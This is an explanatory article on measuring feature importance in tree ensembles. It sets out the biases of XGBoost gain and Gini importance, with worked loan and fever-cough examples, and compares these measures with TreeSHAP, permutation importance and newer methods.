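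Suppose there are eight loan applicants, four of whom defaulted, and the current prediction is 50% for all of them. Each defaulter has a g of −0.5, each of the others has +0.5, and h is always 0.25. With λ = 1 and γ = 0, two possible splits compare as follows:

| Split | Defaulters if yes | Defaulters if no | G and H if yes | G and H if no | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a payment? | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | −1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.50 |
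| Debt above 45% of income? | 2 of 2 | 2 of 6 | −1 and 0.5 | 1 and 1.5 | 0.53 |

The software sorts the applicants by each feature in turn, tries every threshold and keeps the split with the highest gain. Here it chooses debt, and the leaves get scores of 0.67 and −0.40. XGBoost then shrinks these scores by a constant factor so that later trees can improve on them. Debt gets credit for the full gain of 0.53 and the missed payment gets none, although splitting on the missed payment would have gained nearly as much. If all eight applicants have different levels of debt, the software also had seven thresholds to try for debt but only one for the missed payment.

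### Total gain, average gain, split count and cover

A feature's total gain is the sum of the gains of all the splits that use it. This is what gain importance normally means, but XGBoost also offers other measures, and its option named "gain" gives the average per split. Split count, which XGBoost calls "weight", is the number of splits that use the feature. Cover is the number of training cases that pass through those splits, again as a total or an average. An invented example shows how the measures can disagree:

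| Feature | Split count | Total gain | Average gain | Total cover | Average cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 10 | 50 | 5 | 2,000 | 200 |
| Missed payment | 1 | 30 | 30 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Debt is more important by split count and by both totals, while the missed payment is more important by both averages.

The same thing happens with real data. Alibi's *Explaining Tree Models with Path-Dependent Feature Perturbation Tree SHAP*, a tutorial for a software library, examines an XGBoost model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. By split count, every continuous feature ranks above every categorical one, because trees can split on a number such as age repeatedly. By both total and average gain, marital status ranks first, though the model used it in only 151 splits. A bar chart labelled "feature importance" could show any of these rankings.

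Random forests use a measure closely related to gain. The software trains each tree separately on a random sample of the cases and considers only a random subset of the features at each split. It chooses the split that most reduces impurity. For a numeric outcome, impurity is the variance. For a yes-or-no outcome, it is usually the Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of "yes" cases. The software weights each reduction by the share of cases that reach the split, adds up the weighted reductions for each feature and averages these totals over the trees. The result is called mean decrease in impurity or Gini importance. With squared error and no penalties, the gain of a split in a boosted tree equals the weighted impurity reduction times a constant, so many of the faults below affect both kinds of ensemble.

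### Fever and cough

Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, showed that a feature's gain can fall when the model comes to rely on it more. They compared two small models of a patient's risk:

| Fever | Cough | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 0 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 10 |
| Yes | Yes | 80 | 90 |

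Model A outputs 80 only if the patient has both fever and cough, so the two symptoms matter equally. Model B is the same except that it adds 10 whenever the patient has a cough, so cough matters more. Suppose the four combinations of fever and cough are equally common and the outcomes in the data exactly match each model's outputs. Gain is then the fall in the sum of squared errors over the four combinations.

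In Model A, the average is 20 and the squared errors add up to 3 × 20² + 60² = 4,800. The tree splits on fever first. The two cases without fever are both 0, so they have no error left. The two with fever have an average of 40 and squared errors that add up to 2 × 40² = 3,200. Fever's gain is therefore 4,800 − 3,200 = 1,600. Splitting the fever group on cough removes the remaining error, so cough's gain is 3,200.

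In Model B, the average is 25 and the squared errors add up to 5,700. Splitting on fever first would give a gain of 1,600, but splitting on cough gives 2,500, so the tree starts with cough. The second split, on fever, gains the remaining 3,200.

| Tree | Fever's gain | Cough's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, split on fever first | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| Model B, split on cough first | 3,200 | 2,500 |

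Cough's gain has fallen from 3,200 to 2,500 even though the model relies on it more, and fever now appears to be the more important symptom. Lundberg and colleagues found the same fault in split count. Shapley values correctly rank cough first in Model B.

The reversal depends on a tie. In Model A, both symptoms have a gain of 1,600 as the first split, so the software could just as well have split on cough first. Cough's gain would then have been 1,600, and moving to Model B would have raised it, as it should. The more basic problem is that the two possible trees for Model A give every patient the same output, yet one gives cough twice the gain of fever and the other gives it half. Since gain can differ between trees that behave identically, it can't be a faithful measure of the model's behaviour.

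The later split gets more credit because the model raises its output only when both symptoms are present. Most of the error remains until the tree has tested both, so the second test removes it. In a large ensemble, the order of the splits varies from tree to tree, which may offset some of this effect but isn't guaranteed to.

### Features with many distinct values

Gain also favours features that offer many ways to split the data. *Bias in random forest variable importance measures* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2007) showed this with random forests trained on simulated data. Each dataset had 120 cases, one continuous feature and four categorical features with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. The outcome took either of two values with equal probability, independent of all five features. Averaged over 1,000 datasets, Gini importance was much higher for the continuous feature and those with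 many categories, although it should have been equal for all five.

They then made the outcome depend only on the two-category feature, with a probability of 30% in one category and 70% in the other. Gini importance still failed to identify that feature, whose average score was only slightly higher than when it had no effect.

The reason is that the tree searches for the best split, and a feature with more categories offers more splits to try. There is one way to divide two categories into two groups, but 7 ways to divide four, 511 to divide ten and 524,287 to divide twenty. With so many splits, one is likely to look good by chance, much as a researcher who runs hundreds of tests will probably find a significant result.

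Boosted trees have the same problem. *Feature Importance in Gradient Boosting Trees with Cross-Validation Feature Selection* (Adler and Painsky, 2022) used 6,000 cases with one numerical feature and categorical features with 10, 20, 50 and 100 categories. When the outcome was random, the features with 50 and 100 categories together received almost 90% of the gain in a standard boosting program and in Microsoft's LightGBM. When the outcome depended only on the ten-category feature, it received 37% of the gain in the standard program and 42% in LightGBM. CatBoost, which handles categories differently, gave it 91% by its own gain-like measure.

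The researchers also examined 32,769 real requests by Amazon employees for access to company resources. The feature that identifies the resource has 7,518 categories, and both the standard program and LightGBM gave it a large gain. Yet both predicted new cases better without it.

### Credit for fitting noise

An irrelevant feature gets credit because gain on the training data is never negative when the penalties λ and γ are zero. Zhang, Zhang and Li (2023), in *Unbiased Gradient Boosting Decision Tree with Unbiased Feature Importance*, proved this for any split on any feature. Suppose the errors in a group average zero, and a split on an irrelevant feature happens to leave averages of +0.1 on one side and −0.1 on the other. The gain formula squares both averages, so the split appears to help. The software also picks the available split with the highest gain, which makes the credit larger.

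In one example, the outcome is 0.1 times a binary feature plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Two irrelevant features, one with six categories and one continuous, received more gain than the binary feature. This is a hard case because the real effect is tiny compared with the noise.

Li and Melikechi (2026) showed in *Just add noise* that the problem can persist even with a strong effect and unlimited data. Suppose an outcome is the sum of a continuous feature, a binary feature and random noise, each with a variance of 1. The two features contribute equally, but if the trees grow until no error is left, the continuous feature gets two-thirds of the importance and the binary one gets a third. A tree can split on the binary feature only once along any path. Every later split must use the continuous feature, so the error reduction from fitting the noise is all added to that feature's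 importance.

Random forests often grow their trees this deep, while boosted trees are usually shallow. That may be why the fix Li and Melikechi propose, described below, made little difference to XGBoost's rankings in their simulations. But Adler and Painsky's boosted trees were only three levels deep, and the bias toward features with 50 or 100 categories was still large.

These results don't all show that gain misrepresents the model, because a model that has fitted noise in a feature really does use that feature in its predictions. In Adler and Painsky's simulation with one useful feature, that feature received 42% of LightGBM's gain and 55% of the importance under SHAP, which measures effects on the model's output. The model apparently relied heavily on the useless features, and gain somewhat exaggerated that reliance. Measuring importance by shuffling each feature in turn and recording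 the rise in error on new data gave the useful feature 95%.

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) distinguish two kinds of irrelevance in *Null importance*. A feature can be irrelevant because changing it never changes the model's output, or because the best model without it would predict equally well. The resource number in the Amazon data may affect a model's output without being needed for good prediction. Gain measures neither kind of relevance directly, because it records improvement on the data used to build the trees.

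### Correlated features

If two features carry the same information, a tree can use either one, and the feature it uses is assigned the importance. Yasodhara, Asgarian and colleagues (2021), in *On the Trustworthiness of Tree Ensemble Explainability Methods*, tested an extreme example with 1,000 cases and ten redundant features that predicted the outcome equally well. In all 30 runs, XGBoost assigned all the importance to the first feature in the table. Shuffling the columns partly removed this effect.

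A ranking like this can be accurate about the model, which may ignore the other nine features. But readers may also take it to mean that those nine are unrelated to the outcome. Suppose a lender's data contains both monthly and annual income, and the model uses only the monthly figure. The gain chart will give annual income zero importance, and swapping the order of the two columns might reverse the result.

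Boosting can concentrate credit on one of several similar but not identical features. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, simulated a group of five features with correlations of 0.9 and equal effects on the outcome. The top feature's share of the group's importance grew steadily as they added trees to a single model, but stayed flat when they spread the same number of trees over independently trained models and averaged the results. They measured importance with SHAP, but the effect comes from which features the trees split on, so it probably affects gain too.

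Their explanation is that the feature chosen first keeps a slight advantage in fitting the errors that remain. This explanation is less certain than the measurement, because one would expect a similar but not identical feature to become relatively more useful once a tree has used part of the first feature's information.

Correlation between features can give the highest importance to features that have no effect on the outcome. *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* reports impurity importance averaged over 1,000 simulations with random forests. Features that affected the outcome scored highest when all features were independent or equally correlated. When some features were more correlated than others, features with no effect scored highest.

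### No direction and no reasons for one prediction

Gain doesn't show the direction of a feature's effect, such as whether high debt raises or lowers the predicted risk of default. The formula squares the sums of the errors, so their signs disappear. If the four loan applicants who defaulted had repaid and the other four had defaulted, each split in the table would have the same gain as before.

Like any single ranking for the whole model, gain also hides differences between individual predictions. In Alibi's income model, losses on investments ranked below education and sex by average SHAP value, but affected the predictions for some people more than either did.

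The Saabas method is the closest equivalent of gain for a single prediction. It follows an input down the tree and records how the average output changes at each split. For a patient with both symptoms in Model A, the average rises from 20 to 40 at the fever split and then to 80 at the cough split. Fever therefore gets 20 and cough gets 40, although the two symptoms are equally necessary. The method shows whether each feature raised or lowered the prediction, but its results still depend on the order of the splits.

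### Comparing gain with SHAP

Yasodhara and colleagues compared gain with global SHAP importance, which averages the absolute size of a feature's SHAP values over the training set. For the accuracy test, they generated datasets of 300 cases in which each feature was equally likely to be continuous or binary. They multiplied each feature by a random coefficient between −10 and 10 and summed the results. The label was 1 if the sum was above the median and 0 otherwise. They treated the ranking of features by coefficient size as correct and counted how often each method put a feature in its correct place.

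The table shows the results for XGBoost models with five features, over 50 runs. A random ranking would put a given feature in the right place 20% of the time.

| Feature's rank by coefficient | Gain | SHAP | Gain, noise added to inputs | SHAP, noise added to inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 50% | 44% | 46% |
| 2 | 46% | 44% | 40% | 52% |
| 3 | 32% | 30% | 30% | 44% |

The models predicted well, with an average area under the ROC curve of 92.6% (50% is guessing and 100% is perfect), but both methods ranked the most important feature first only about half the time. Across all features, their rankings correlated with the coefficients at 0.3 to 0.4, falling to about 0.2 as the number of features increased. SHAP did slightly better overall, but a 6-percentage-point difference is only three runs out of 50.

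The test probably makes both methods look worse than they are. To make a binary feature, the researchers drew a number between 0 and 1 for each case and split the numbers at a random threshold. If the threshold was 0.99, the feature had the same value in almost every case and could hardly affect the labels, even with the largest coefficient. A correct ranking by importance would then differ from the ranking by coefficient. The test also measures whether the methods recover how the data were generated, not whether they match what the model learned.

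In the stability tests, the researchers trained pairs of models and correlated their importance rankings. They used simulated data and four real datasets, on forest fires, concrete, fuel consumption and company finances. In one test, they added noise to each feature in the second model's training data, with a standard deviation half that of the feature. For forest fires, the average correlation was about 0.2 for gain and 0.5 for SHAP. For company finances, which had 892 features, it was 0.2 or lower for both, though they ran the test only five times on this dataset.

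Changing the models' settings, such as the number and depth of the trees, reduced stability less. On the forest fires dataset, the correlation was about 0.6 for gain and 0.9 for SHAP. SHAP's advantage appeared mainly with XGBoost and was much less clear with random forests and another boosting program. The two models in each pair made similar predictions, so a user would have had little reason to expect different explanations. But low stability doesn't prove that either explanation is unfaithful, since two models can reach similar predictions by relying on different features.

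### Repairs that change the training

Some repairs stop the software from favouring features with many possible splits. Strobl and colleagues recommended conditional inference forests, which first choose a feature with a statistical test that accounts for its number of categories, then look for the best threshold. The test alone wasn't enough, because random forests usually draw each tree's training cases with replacement, and the resulting duplicates exaggerate chance patterns, especially for features with many categories. Strobl and colleagues therefore also drew the cases without replacement. They measured importance by shuffling features, whereas *Conditional Inference Trees and Forests for Feature Selection* (2026) applies the impurity score to trees that choose features with such a test.

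The statistical tests take a lot of computing time. Adler and Painsky instead chose each split by cross-validation, finding the best threshold on part of the data and scoring it on the rest. In their simulation, the useful feature's share of the gain rose to 99.5%. On the Amazon data, the resource number's importance fell almost to zero. Prediction errors were similar to those of the established programs, though slightly larger on some datasets.

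Li and Melikechi's fix is simpler. They add a tiny random number to every value of a categorical feature, so that it has as many possible thresholds as a continuous one. They tested this on simulated datasets of 200 cases with 25 continuous and 25 binary features. Five features of each kind affected the outcome. An ordinary random forest often ranked all 25 continuous features above the binary ones. When the features were independent and their effects linear, the fix raised the probability that a relevant feature outranked an irrelevant one from 0.80 to 0.94. On 51 real datasets, the added noise hardly changed prediction error.

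This method shares the credit for fitting noise more evenly but doesn't remove it. In the example with two equal features, each gets half the total importance, including half the credit for fitting noise. The ranking improves, but the importance values are still too high.

All these methods produce a new model. They can't explain a model that a lender has already used to deny a loan, because the new trees may rely on different features.

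### Scoring the splits on held-out data

Other corrections leave the trees unchanged and recalculate the gain on cases not used to build them. In a random forest, these can be the roughly 37% of cases that each tree's random sample leaves out. Zhou and Hooker (2019), in *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods*, used held-out cases to correct the bias toward features with many possible splits. Loecher (2020), in *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees*, identified what several such corrections have in common and pointed out that including the training cases also biases SHAP values.

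Sun (2022), in *Individualized and Global Feature Attributions for Gradient Boosted Trees*, rewrote gain in a form that makes clear why this works. For a tree trained with squared error, and apart from a constant factor,

total gain of a feature = Σ (feature's contribution to the tree's output × error left by the earlier trees)

where the sum runs over the training cases. The contributions are those of the Saabas method, which Sun adjusts to allow for λ. If Model A is the first tree and the starting prediction is 0, the error left for each patient is simply the outcome. Only the patient with both symptoms has an outcome other than 0. Fever contributes 20 for that patient and cough 40, so the products are 20 × 80 = 1,600 and 40 × 80 = 3,200, exactly the gains calculated earlier.

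A feature that has only fitted noise also gets a positive total on the training cases, because training fits the feature's contributions to the errors on those cases. On new cases, the contributions no longer match the errors, and the positive and negative products tend to cancel.

Zhang and colleagues proposed a version of gain importance for boosted trees that gives an irrelevant feature a score of zero on average. Recalculating the reduction in loss on held-out data would make that average negative, so they combine errors from the training data with errors from held-out data, using equal numbers of held-out cases from the two sides of each split. Sun questions whether zero is the right target, since no one has defined a true importance for a useless feature, and reports that negative scores can help identify such features.

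Zhang and colleagues tested their corrected gain on 14 real datasets with more than 30 features each, training new models on only the top 10%, 20% or 30% of features. On average, the models predicted better with features chosen by corrected gain than with those chosen by ordinary gain, SHAP or shuffling.

This is good evidence that the corrected score finds features that help prediction, but these may not be the features the model relies on. Suppose a lender's model has overfitted to an applicant's postcode and denies a loan partly because of it. Held-out gain may give the postcode a score near zero because the postcode doesn't help predict new defaults. Ordinary gain would be more likely to reveal that the model uses it. Held-out scoring also doesn't solve the problem of fever and cough, and it still doesn't explain individual predictions.

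### Uses of gain

Gain takes almost no extra computing time, which makes it useful for a first look at a model. Developers can use it to find features that the trees never split on, which can't affect the predictions. A surprisingly high gain can also point to a mistake, such as an identification number left in the data.

The next step is to check whether the feature helps with new cases. Zhang and colleagues did this with a chemical dataset. Removing a feature with 224 categories raised LightGBM's area under the ROC curve from 0.779 to 0.787, while removing one with 11 categories lowered it to 0.772.

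Gain is also a quick way to compare many models. Caraker and colleagues trained 200 XGBoost models and used gain to select up to 30 that relied on different features. They switched to SHAP for the explanations.

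## Shapley values and other alternatives to gain

Gain depends on the order of the splits. Shapley values avoid this by averaging over every order, and they can also explain a single prediction. Lundberg and colleagues proposed TreeSHAP, a fast way to compute Shapley values for tree ensembles, in the same paper as the fever and cough models.

### Fever and cough again

Take a patient with both symptoms, and suppose again that the four combinations of symptoms are equally common. The Shapley values follow from the model's average output for patients who share the symptoms in the left-hand column:

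| Known symptoms | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 25 |
| Fever | 40 | 45 |
| Cough | 40 | 50 |
| Both | 80 | 90 |

In Model A, fever adds 20 if it is added first and 40 if it is added second, so its average credit is 30. Cough also gets 30. In Model B, cough adds 25 or 45, so it gets 35, while fever still gets 30. Cough's effect is 5 points larger in Model B in either order, and its credit also rises by 5 points.

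Lundberg and colleagues call this consistency. The Saabas method lacks this property, since it lowers cough's credit from 40 in Model A to 25 in Model B.

They also showed Model A to 34 people and asked them to divide the 60-point rise in risk between the two symptoms. The most common answer was an equal split, with 30 points for each symptom. This is evidence that the equal split is a plausible explanation, but not that it is a faithful one.

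### How TreeSHAP avoids trying every subset

The algorithm finds the average output for a given set of known features by walking down the tree. At a split on a known feature, it follows the patient's branch. At any other split, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that went that way. Doing this separately for every set would be too slow.

TreeSHAP handles all the sets in a single pass because the weight with which a set reaches a leaf depends only on the features along the path to that leaf, and the Shapley formula weights sets only by their size. The algorithm can therefore keep one running total for each set size as it moves down the tree. At each leaf, it calculates how much the total differs with and without each feature on the path.

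In Model A, the leaf for patients with both symptoms outputs 80, and every other leaf outputs 0. If neither symptom's status is known, a quarter of the weight reaches the leaf that outputs 80. If one symptom is known to be present, half does, and if both are, all of it does. Multiplying these fractions by 80 gives the 20, 40 and 80 in the table.

TreeSHAP's computing time grows with T × L × D² for T trees with up to L leaves and a depth of D. Trying every subset of M features would take time proportional to T × L × 2ᴹ. Lundberg and colleagues report that TreeSHAP took 0.08 seconds to explain a prediction from a model with 100 features and 1,000 trees of depth 10.

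### Two ways to treat an absent feature

The version just described is called path-dependent, because it fills in absent features by following the training data down the tree. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) added a version, now usually called interventional TreeSHAP, that fills them in with values from a reference set. It sends the applicant and one reference case down the tree together. Where they would take different branches, it follows both and records whose value led to each. It then computes the credit at the leaves and averages the results over the reference set, which had 200 cases in their experiments.

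The two versions give the same result when the features are independent, as in the fever and cough example, but can differ when features are correlated. Suppose half of all applicants have missed a payment, half have high debt, and 90% have either both problems or neither. A model outputs 1 if the applicant has missed a payment and 0 otherwise, so it never uses debt. The applicant being scored has both problems.

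Following the data, high debt is informative. Among applicants with high debt, 90% have missed a payment, so learning about the debt first raises the average output from 0.5 to 0.9. Learning about it second adds nothing. Substituting reference values never changes the output through debt, so debt gets no credit:

| Treatment of the absent feature | Credit for missed payment | Credit for debt |
|---|---|---|
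| Average over similar applicants in the data | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Substitute values from a reference set | 0.5 | 0 |

Substitution gives the right answer about the model here, but it runs the model on unusual inputs. Half of the reference cases have low debt, and combining that with the applicant's missed payment produces a profile that only 5% of applicants have. If the two features always agreed, no applicant would have it. The unusual inputs do no harm in this example because the model doesn't use debt. If the model used both features, the credit assigned to each would depend partly on the model's outputs for rare or nonexistent profiles.

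### The same model with a different tree

Path-dependent TreeSHAP only approximates the average over similar applicants. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) traces the error to an implicit assumption that the features used in the splits are independent of the other features.

The result therefore depends on how the tree is built. If the model in the example is a tree with a single split on missed payments, path-dependent TreeSHAP gives debt no credit, because the tree never splits on debt. But another tree could split on debt first and then on missed payments in both branches. A random forest might build such a tree, since it considers only some features at each split. The second tree gives every applicant the same output as the first, yet path-dependent TreeSHAP gives debt 0.2 and the missed payment 0.3.

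Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues constructed two trees that compute the same function in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023). Path-dependent TreeSHAP ranked the features differently between the two trees for a sizeable share of inputs, while the interventional values were identical. Path-dependent TreeSHAP therefore shares a fault with gain, since both can give different explanations for models that behave identically.

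The interventional version takes longer to compute, because its running time grows with the size of the reference set and a small set gives noisy results. Filom and colleagues note that this version had become the default in the SHAP software, whose documentation recommended 100 to 1,000 reference cases.

### Explaining the model or the data

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that neither way of handling absent features is right in every case. Substituting reference values shows which inputs this particular model used, while averaging over similar cases shows what each fact about a person reveals about the prediction, given how such facts occur together in the data.

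A linear model trained on health survey data from 25,535 people used age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement, but not body mass index (BMI), to predict death within five years. Averaging over similar people still gave BMI some of the credit, because it correlates with the features in the model, while substitution gave it none.

For loan denials, they recommend substitution. They tested this with a logistic regression that predicted defaults on LendingClub loans. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one at a time. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a logistic regression the interventional value of a feature is exactly the amount by which the log-odds fall when that feature is set to its average.

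The other treatment, averaging over similar cases, did better in an experiment on gene activity. In a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, it recovered more of the 40. A biologist looking for causes doesn't care which of several correlated genes a particular model happened to use.

Others think one treatment is wrong. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, used causal theory to argue for substitution. They think SHAP's developers were right to use substitution in their software but shouldn't have described it as an approximation to something better. Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, object that averaging over similar cases lets any number of redundant features share the credit for a single function. If a sensitive feature correlates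 perfectly with a harmless one, both get the same credit, whichever one the model uses.

Chen and colleagues think this property could reveal that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature its developers left out, though they concede that an ordinary correlation analysis could also do this. The case for substitution is stronger for a lender that must say what its model relied on.

### Dependence on the reference

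Substitution does not determine which reference to use. Suppose a lender's model gives every secured loan a risk score of 1. It gives an unsecured loan a score of 0 if the applicant has a high income and 4 if not. An applicant with a high income who asks for a secured loan therefore gets a score of 1.

| Reference | Credit for secured loan | Credit for high income |
|---|---|---|
| Unsecured loan, high income | +1 | 0 |
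| Unsecured loan, low income | −1 | −2 |
| All four combinations, equally common | 0 | −0.5 |

The secured loan appears to raise the score, lower it or make no difference, depending on the reference. Each row correctly answers a different question. The first explains why the score is higher than that of a high earner with an unsecured loan, and the second why it is lower than that of a low earner with one. Sarpong and Commey recommend that anyone who reports attributions also state the reference they used. This lets readers check the explanation, but it doesn't help a lender choose a reference.

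### Misranked features

The last row of the table also illustrates a more fundamental objection. The secured loan guarantees a score of 1 whatever the applicant's income, yet its Shapley value is 0 and income's is −0.5. The loan's effect is −0.5 if it is added before income and +0.5 if it is added after, which averages to 0.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction. By this definition, only the type of loan is relevant in the example. The paper proves that for yes-or-no functions with any number of variables, irrelevant features can get more credit than relevant ones. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives a decision tree in which an irrelevant feature has the largest absolute Shapley value. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023)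 also found predictions on standard datasets where an irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one.

The proof rules out reading a Shapley ranking as a list of the features that settled a prediction. This objection is again about sufficiency, and it doesn't show that Shapley values are wrong as a measure of each feature's share of the difference from the reference. Income gets credit because high earners have lower scores on average, which is true of this model. The proof also doesn't establish how often serious misrankings occur in practice, and the paper leaves open which kinds of function produce them.

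### Shared credit for interactions

A single number per feature also does not show whether features act separately or together. In Model A, the patient's risk falls from 80 to 0 if either symptom goes away. In a second model, each symptom adds 60 points, so the output rises from −40 with neither symptom to 80 with both. Both models give this patient Shapley values of 30 and 30, but in the second, curing the fever would lower the output only to 20.

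Lundberg and colleagues proposed SHAP interaction values to separate the two cases. For Model A, these values give each symptom 20 points of its own and the combination another 20. For the additive model, the combination gets 0. But the result is a table with an entry for every pair of features. It takes longer to compute by a factor of the number of features and is harder to turn into a short list of reasons.

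### Permutation importance

Permutation importance is a simpler way to measure how much a model as a whole relies on a feature. The analyst randomly shuffles that feature's values among the test cases and records how much the model's error rises.

Permutation importance handles the fever and cough example correctly. In Model A, shuffling either symptom raises the mean squared error by 1,600 on average. In Model B, the increase is still 1,600 for fever but 2,050 for cough. These increases depend only on the model's outputs and the test data, so the order of the splits can't affect them.

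Like gain, permutation importance doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers a prediction, and it can't explain an individual prediction. Because it measures error, it can also give a low score to a feature that changes many predictions without making them more or less accurate. Shuffling also breaks the links between features, which is why *Local MDI+* (Liang, Rewolinski and colleagues, 2025) describes permutation importance as performing poorly when features are highly correlated.

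### Exact perturbation scores

Gajewski, Karczmarz and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate Estimation of Feature Importance Faithfulness for Tree Models*, turned a faithfulness test into a way of ranking features. The test, PGI, adds a little noise to the top features and measures how much the output changes. They squared each change, which makes it possible to calculate the result exactly for tree ensembles.

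Suppose an applicant's debt is 0.3 standard deviations below the threshold of a tree's only split, and crossing it would change the score by 3. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, the chance of crossing is 16%, so the average squared change is 0.16 × 3², or about 1.4. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the chance is 0.1% and the average squared change is about 0.01. In a larger ensemble, the algorithm computes the chance that the noisy input lands in each possible pair of leaves, so its computing time grows with the square of the number of nodes.

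This precision helps mainly with small models. Given the same computing time, ordinary random sampling had an average error of 6% to 16% on single trees, but only about 1% to 2% on models with up to 40 trees.

To rank the features for one prediction, they start with the feature whose noise changes the output most, then add the one that increases the change most in combination with it, and so on. They compared this with path-dependent TreeSHAP on data about wine quality, house prices and Parkinson's disease. On the larger models, the methods often disagreed about the most important feature:

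| Standard deviation of the noise | Wine: same top feature | Houses: same top feature | Parkinson's: same top feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13% | 19% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 21% | 30% | 23% |
| 1.0 | 39% | 57% | 37% |

Perturbation scores agree more with SHAP values as the amount of noise increases, probably because small noise can only move a case across nearby thresholds, while SHAP compares the case with the whole range of the training data. An applicant with debt far above every threshold could have a high SHAP value for debt but a perturbation score near zero when the noise is small.

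The new ranking usually did better on squared PGI, the measure it was designed to optimise, but no ranking was clearly best on other tests. When Gajewski and colleagues replaced the top features with random values, they found no significant difference on two datasets and an advantage for small-noise rankings on house prices. SHAP did better when they removed the top features and retrained.

### Local MDI+

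Local MDI+ is meant to correct flaws in impurity importance and apply it to single cases. It relies on the fact that a decision tree makes the same predictions as a linear regression with one variable per split. Each variable records whether a case went left, went right or never reached the split.

Liang and colleagues include the original feature values alongside these variables in a new regression that penalizes large coefficients. They fit it to all the cases, including those left out of the tree's random sample. To score a feature for one case, they multiply the value of each of the feature's variables by that variable's coefficient, sum the products, and average the sums over the trees.

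They compared it with TreeSHAP, LIME and Local MDI, an earlier method that adds up the impurity reductions along a case's path, on random forests for 12 datasets. For each training case, they kept the features that a method ranked highest, replaced the rest with their averages, and trained a new forest on the result. The table shows each method's average place among the four, based on how well the new forests predicted the unaltered test cases:

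| Method | Top 10% of features kept | Top 40% of features kept |
|---|---|---|
| Local MDI+ | 1.25 | 1.08 |
| LIME | 2.17 | 2.33 |
| TreeSHAP | 2.83 | 3.08 |
| Local MDI | 3.75 | 3.50 |

The order of the first three was the same with gradient boosting, to which Local MDI doesn't apply. One simulation had 250 cases and 100 features. Half of the features were correlated with one another, and six of these affected the outcome. When the correlation was extreme, only Local MDI+ still ranked those six highest. Local MDI+ took 0.011 to 0.045 seconds per case on forests of 100 trees with at least five cases per leaf, compared with 0.007 to 0.010 for TreeSHAP.

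These results support using Local MDI+ to find features that predict the outcome, but they don't show that it explains the forest. The new regression learns from the actual outcomes and includes terms that weren't in the forest, so its scores, like those from retrained trees, can't explain an existing model's denials.

### Comparing the rankings by removal

TreeSHAP's best results come from its developers. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg and colleagues compared eight explanation methods using 21 measures, and TreeSHAP came first overall on all three datasets. Eighteen of the measures involve removing or keeping the top-ranked features in various ways. The other three are speed, local accuracy and consistency, and exact Shapley values have the last two by definition. They left out tests that retrain the model because these can mislead.

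In September 2026, Padi, Morampudi and colleagues ran such a test, which included gain, in *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing*. Their XGBoost models predicted whether a student would answer the next question correctly, using 13 features such as the problem's difficulty and the student's past accuracy. The data came from an online tutoring system, with 2.6 million answers from 2012 and 241,000 from 2009.

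They ranked the features by average absolute SHAP value, gain and permutation importance, removed the top ones, and retrained. The table gives the area under the ROC curve on new students, so a lower number means a better ranking. With all 13 features, the area was 0.777 for 2012 and 0.786 for 2009.

| Data and number of features removed | TreeSHAP | Gain | Permutation | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
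| 2012: 1 | 0.733 | 0.733 | 0.733 | 0.767 |
| 2012: 3 | 0.715 | 0.712 | 0.711 | 0.757 |
| 2012: 5 | 0.647 | 0.647 | 0.668 | 0.750 |
| 2012: 7 | 0.632 | 0.632 | 0.586 | 0.708 |
| 2012: 9 | 0.568 | 0.596 | 0.568 | 0.688 |
| 2009: 1 | 0.763 | 0.784 | 0.763 | 0.780 |
| 2009: 3 | 0.739 | 0.750 | 0.739 | 0.772 |
| 2009: 5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.705 | 0.762 |
| 2009: 7 | 0.627 | 0.633 | 0.630 | 0.730 |
| 2009: 9 | 0.594 | 0.594 | 0.598 | 0.710 |

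All three rankings usually beat random removal by a wide margin. Across 12 comparisons, including a test with two features removed, TreeSHAP had the best result, alone or tied, in 9, permutation importance in 8 and gain in 5. Gain's worst result came on the 2009 data, where removing its first choice hurt less than removing a random feature. There were many ties because the methods often chose the same features. With only 13 features to choose from, any two lists of nine must share at least five.

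Padi and colleagues also found that the two versions of TreeSHAP ranked the features almost identically, with correlations of 0.989 and 0.996, even though some features were strongly correlated with each other. The choice between versions may therefore matter little for a global ranking. But averaging over thousands of cases could hide large differences for individuals. They did not test for such differences.

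A mistake they made shows how a retraining test can reject a ranking that is probably faithful. An early version of the skill-difficulty feature accidentally revealed the correct labels in the training data. The model learned to depend on it, and performance on new students fell from about 0.77 to 0.63. TreeSHAP gave the feature 36% of the total importance, consistent with the model's heavy reliance on it. But the ranking failed the retraining test, and passed only after the researchers fixed the feature.

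## How feature rankings change when a model is retrained

A lender that retrains its model may get nearly the same predictions but a different ranking of important features. Each ranking can be accurate for its own model, so the change doesn't show that either is wrong. A ranking that stays the same isn't necessarily accurate either, since an alphabetical list of features would stay the same after any retraining without explaining the model's predictions.

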